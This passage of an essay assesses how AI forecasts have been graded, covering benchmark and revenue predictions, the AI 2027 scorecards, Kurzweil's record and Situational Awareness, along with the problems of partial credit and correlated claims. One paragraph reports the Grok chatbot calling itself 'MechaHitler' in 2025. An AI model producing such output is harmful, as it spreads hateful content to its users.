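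Forecasters could also give a range that they thought 80% likely to contain the answer. On average across the seven questions in the table, 77% of the ranges did, though on AI revenue only 58% did. The average is close to 80%, but it is limited evidence of good calibration because the 906 ranges covered only seven outcomes, and everyone who misjudged AI revenue did so in the same year for much the same reasons.

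The other four questions asked whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecaster gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and all three questions resolved yes. The average Brier score for these three forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% every time. OpenAI dropped the fourth category, persuasion, so that question got no answer.

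In the weapons question, the rating would rise if a model either helped experts develop a new kind of threat or gave much better help to people with only basic training. Many forecasters argued that the first was too hard, and they were apparently right. But they didn't expect the second either, and it happened, which was enough to raise the rating. When any one of several conditions is enough, forecasters need to consider the one that is easiest to meet.

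Grading benchmark forecasts did little to settle the argument about when general AI will arrive. People who expected it after 2030 forecast the benchmarks slightly more accurately than people who expected it sooner, but the difference could easily be due to chance. This isn't very surprising, since someone can expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still think they have little to do with general ability.

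### Rulings on numbers

Even these questions needed somebody to decide which number was the answer.

- **RE-Bench:** The result came from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher, but had no result.
- **Cybench:** Anthropic had rebuilt only 39 of the 40 tasks for the test that produced the 82%.
- **OSWorld:** Epoch AI first published a result of 66.3% and later changed it to 72.6%. The benchmark's maintainers had also altered most of the tasks in July, so the starting score and the final score come from different tests.
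- **FrontierMath:** The 24% for o3 was OpenAI's own measurement, while the final result was Epoch AI's. Epoch AI's highest score for o3 was 18.7%.
- **Revenue:** The starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion.

Most of these choices change the size of an error but not its direction. The OSWorld forecast was too low by 6 or 13 points, depending on which figure is used. Correcting the revenue baseline reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion, far short of $30.4 billion.

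Forecasters were too optimistic about scores on SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions were the reason, since other analyses put the error rate at 5% to 10% and 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model. But OpenAI's later audit put the error rate at 16% or more, and leaked answers can hide such errors by letting models solve faulty questions. The forecasters may therefore have judged the models' abilities roughly correctly but underestimated the benchmark's flaws.

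### Were forecasters too slow?

People's forecasts of AI scores on FrontierMath were much less accurate over longer periods. In 2025 the median expert on LEAP expected a score of 75% by 2030, but according to Todd, the best score was 94% by September 2026. Todd had forecast 32% for the end of 2026, and AI had already reached 40% a year before that date.

This fits the rest of Todd's review, in which nearly everyone except company leaders had expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. As a rule of thumb, he suggests reading a company leader's forecast of six months as six to eighteen months.

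The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an open problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and making new discoveries.

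He gives two other reasons for his mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also extrapolated scores in a straight line. Benchmark scores tend to follow a curve on which going from 10% to 20% takes about as much progress as going from 2% to 4%, so a low score can rise quickly.

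Grading in 2026 reveals more forecasts that were too low than too high, because a forecast for 2030 can already have been exceeded but can't yet be shown to be too high. For example, Todd's forecast of $225 billion in AI revenue for the end of 2026 may turn out too high, but it was still unresolved when he wrote.

This can't explain the whole pattern. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Forecasters underestimated how fast AI's capabilities and revenue would grow, but most were right that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or GDP.

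### Grading a story

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a possible future in which a fictional company, OpenBrain, automates its own research and builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. The story contains dozens of claims about companies, computing power, spies and governments. It is a compound forecast, but it has no rule for combining its conditions.

*AI 2027* also describes faster progress than its authors expected on average. They thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their medians were later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the co-authors, suggests treating the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

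In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the pace of actual progress with the predicted pace for 15 numerical predictions from the scenario and its supporting research. They judged the rest of the text about 2025 sentence by sentence. In the scenario, an AI company reaches a valuation of $500 billion in June 2025, two or three months after publication. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, after about six months, so progress was between a third and a half as fast as predicted.

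Lifland and Kokotajlo combined the results by category and estimated that progress was at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. If each prediction counts equally, the mean is 75% and the median 84%. They preferred the lower figure because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which they consider less important than what AI can do with it. That is sensible, but the scenario had set no weights in advance, and the choice of weights changes the projected dates. The scenario's climax, from fully automated coding to superintelligence, takes up 2027, or months 21 to 33 after publication. At 65% of the pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 84%, it would run from about May 2027 to July 2028.

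Some of the individual grades were just as sensitive. The grade for METR's 80% time horizon depended on which curve counted as the prediction. The horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the forecasting model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the published graph, which contained an error.

The lowest grade, 17%, was for "uplift", meaning how much AI speeds up research on AI software. In a reply on Second Thoughts, one of the authors called the measure "more of an educated guess", since nobody can observe it directly. The grade was low mostly because the authors lowered their estimate of uplift for early 2025. They did so after METR ran a controlled trial, following the scenario's publication, in which software developers took longer with AI tools. From that lower starting point, uplift could increase substantially during the year and still end it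 about where the scenario had begun. The AI Futures Project (2026) conceded that the grade was arguably too harsh.

The predictions without numbers took even more judgement to grade. The scenario describes advertisements in which an AI agent orders a burrito, and Lifland and Kokotajlo counted this as correct because OpenAI advertised an agent that booked a trip. The scenario also describes coding agents that take instructions through Slack or Teams. Few people used them that way, but people did use them more independently, so Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the prediction was right in spirit. They had also expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but judged the real lead to be two months at most.

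The scenario's claim that no AI would misbehave as badly as Microsoft's Bing chatbot had in 2023 was harder to grade. In 2025, Elon Musk's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". A footnote in the scenario excluded behaviour that users had deliberately provoked, but Grok's behaviour was only partly provoked. The graders left the incident as a "potential counterexample".

### The same story, graded again

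By August 2026 Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70% to 90%. They had more data by then, but they had also changed the list of predictions. They had removed older ones, including those for mid-2025 scores on benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, where progress had been surprisingly slow, and had begun grading public and internal uplift separately. It's unclear how much of the improvement came from AI progress and how much from the new list.

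The largest error was about public attention to AI. The survey the forecasters had chosen to measure it showed no increase, although AI seemed much more prominent to them, and they wondered whether they should have picked another measure. One reader trusted the survey more, because people who work on AI mostly hear from others who care about it. Someone else suggested that public attention shouldn't count when the question is how fast AI is improving. That's a fair point, but removing the worst result after seeing it would have raised the score, whatever the reason for removing it.

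They also judged the scenario's mid-2026 section as more of a miss. In it, China's government merges the country's AI projects and pours resources into computing power, which hadn't happened. A pace can't describe this error, because China was doing something else rather than moving towards the predicted event at 70% speed.

The August update describes it as somewhat reassuring that three other forecasting methods gave dates close to those from the graded scenario. Less than three months later, METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this put AI's contribution to the speed of research five months ahead of the scenario. Under even their most aggressive model, such a large acceleration had less than a 4% chance. The agreement between the methods was less informative than it seemed, because they shared authors and much of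 their evidence.

Outsiders reached different verdicts:

| Grader | Verdict on the scenario |
|---|---|
| A reader, autumn 2025 | About one month behind |
| Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026 | 65% of the pace |
| An independent tracker, 2026 | 27 of 53 claims confirmed, ahead or on track |
| Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | 70% to 90% of the pace |

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that every prediction the scenario made for August had essentially come true by the end of September. The match was not exact, since the scenario expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of the year and the best score at the end of December was still four points short.

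*AI 2027 Tracker* (2026) counts 27 of 53 claims as successes, or 51%. But nine of the 53 were not yet testable, and 13 were only "emerging". The 27 successes would be 87% of the other 31, whose status was clearer. Only 14 claims, or 26% of the total, had been confirmed.

### Kurzweil's predictions for 2009

Ray Kurzweil made many predictions about 2009 and 2019 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, he reviewed 147 of those for 2009 and counted 115 as correct and another 12 as essentially correct, a success rate of 86%. His earlier count was 102 out of 108.

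Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, asked volunteers to rate Kurzweil's predictions independently. *Assessing Kurzweil* reports that they judged 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group judged 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false. The share Kurzweil himself judged correct was at least twice as high as either group's.

Vanity may be part of the reason Kurzweil graded his predictions more favorably than the raters did, but there are other explanations. Kurzweil and Armstrong divided the text into predictions differently, and Kurzweil himself counted 108 in one tally and 147 in another. They could also interpret the same sentence differently. In the discussion of *Assessing Kurzweil*, one reader pointed out that "X is Y" can mean always, usually, or at least once. If a book says that people talk to their computers, Kurzweil can point to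 someone who does, while a rater may see everyone in the office typing. Kurzweil also knew what he had meant. Raters who misunderstand a prediction will mostly judge it false, because most random claims about the future are false.

Predictions with several parts are harder to grade consistently. Another reader scored Kurzweil at only 10% to 20% on a set of predictions where Armstrong had scored him above 50%. The reader required every part of a prediction to be right, while Armstrong allowed "weakly true" if most of it was. That difference could produce a gap this large even if the two graders agreed about every fact. If each prediction had three independent parts and Kurzweil got 60% of the parts right, he would get all three right 22% of the time and at least two right 65% of the time.

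*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) used Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* as one of five case studies. Later, 34 volunteers produced 3,078 ratings of the book's predictions for 2019, and *Assessing Kurzweil predictions about 2019* (2020) reports that more than half of those predictions were strongly wrong. They looked ten years further ahead than the book's predictions for 2009, which evidently gave them more ways to be wrong.

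### Narrow and broad readings

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that predicted AGI by 2027 and a race between the United States and China. A scorecard on its second anniversary rated three major predictions as on track, one as wrong and two as open, and left two to be graded later.

Aschenbrenner received the "wrong" for predicting that openly available models would fade as American companies kept their best methods secret. By the scorecard's estimate, Chinese open models were about three to six months behind the leaders by mid-2026. His prediction was right in the narrow sense that the very best models were still private, but wrong in the broader sense, because almost anyone could download something nearly as good a few months later.

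The scorecard's creator chose the broad reading and admitted that the verdict depended on it. The broad reading seems better, but not by a huge margin, because the essay argued that companies should guard their models like state secrets, and this advice makes much less sense if rivals can catch up in months. One critic agreed that the prediction had missed but disputed that it was a *clear* miss, since investors were still investing heavily in the companies with private models. In the comments on *How did Leo do* (2026), an earlier evaluation, the scorecard's creator also wondered whether "wrong" was too strong.

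The earlier evaluation, from March, rated a different prediction the clearest miss, but it was too early to grade that prediction. Aschenbrenner expected AI revenue to reach an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, and the most generous estimate in March was $60 billion. By Todd's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic together had $100 billion by July, so the prediction came true roughly on time if it was about the whole industry. If it was about a single company, it was still well short in September, when Anthropic was at around $65 billion.

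### Choosing and counting the claims

The choice of claims to grade can determine the result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects the "loudest" public predictions about AI. By August, five had been settled and only one had come true, the prediction of a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four misses included claims by Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Loud predictions are usually extreme, so this result isn't evidence that forecasters in general expected too much. Todd found that forecasters expected too little over much of the same period.

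Forecasters can also easily build a perfect record by making safe predictions. Luu, who reviewed the records of well-known futurists, scores the economist Bryan Caplan at 100% and attributes this mostly to conservative predictions and to betting against other people's bad ones. Counting correct predictions gives an easy claim the same credit as a hard one. Lifland and Kokotajlo marked a passage in *AI 2027* about how companies train models to follow written rules as true but easy, because it was already true when they published it.

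One remedy is to weight a success by how surprising it was. If informed people would have given one claim a 95% chance and another 10%, and both come true, the log score's logarithm makes the second count about 45 times as much. But few scenarios include such probabilities, and a grader who estimates them afterwards already knows what happened.

Linked predictions cause another kind of overcounting. If AI companies buy more chips than expected, predictions about total computing power, the leading company's share and the cost of data centres may all prove correct. If seven such predictions have a pairwise correlation of 0.7, their average is only about as informative as 1.3 independent predictions (7 / (1 + 6 × 0.7)). This overcounting is a better argument for Lifland and Kokotajlo's category averages than the one they gave.

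Partial credit also changes the measured success rate. The annual State of AI Report ends with predictions, which its team grades a year later. Of the 69 graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. The success rate is 48% if only full hits count and 57% if partial hits count half. One partial hit was a forecast that opposition to data centres would become a campaign issue *and* affect the results of the 2026 elections. It received partial credit because only the first part had happened, but it would have been a miss if both parts were required.

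Authors who grade their own forecasts aren't always lenient. Kurzweil was very lenient, but Lifland and Kokotajlo were, if anything, harsher on their scenario than outside readers were. When people bet on a forecast, each side has a reason to dispute the other's grading. Self-grading has no such opponent, but publishing each claim with its evidence and verdict, as both *AI 2027* scorecards do, gives critics some chance to dispute the grades.

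### What are the details good for?

A detailed scenario is almost certain to contain at least one false claim. If the 53 claims in the tracker were independent and each had an 80% chance of being true, about 42 should turn out true, but the chance that all 53 do would be about 1 in 140,000.

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague", and chose to make their scenario specific even though that meant describing only one of many possible futures. They also invited people to argue with it and planned prizes for the best alternatives. Their method is to write a detailed path, later check whether events are roughly following it, and then speed up or slow down the rest of the forecast.

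The record so far supports part of this defence. The scenario included a figure for uplift in early 2025, so METR's trial could show that this starting figure was too high. It also described China's response, so it was clear in 2026 that the response hadn't come. Neither result would have contradicted a vaguer forecast that AI will soon transform research.

The last step is less convincing because it assumes that one speed, 65% in February, applies to the whole scenario. Nine months later, the part that mattered most for the scenario's ending seemed to be ahead of schedule. Stretching the remaining dates by half would have moved them in the wrong direction.

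Details also mislead some readers. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the scenario saying that they did not know when AGI would arrive and that 2027 had only been their most likely year. Presumably they did so because too many people had taken the story as a plain forecast.

The planned prizes for alternative scenarios could help more than further rounds of grading, because a pace of 70% is hard to interpret by itself. If someone had written an equally specific story in April 2025 in which AI progress stalled, graders could check both stories against the same facts and compare them only on the claims where they differed.
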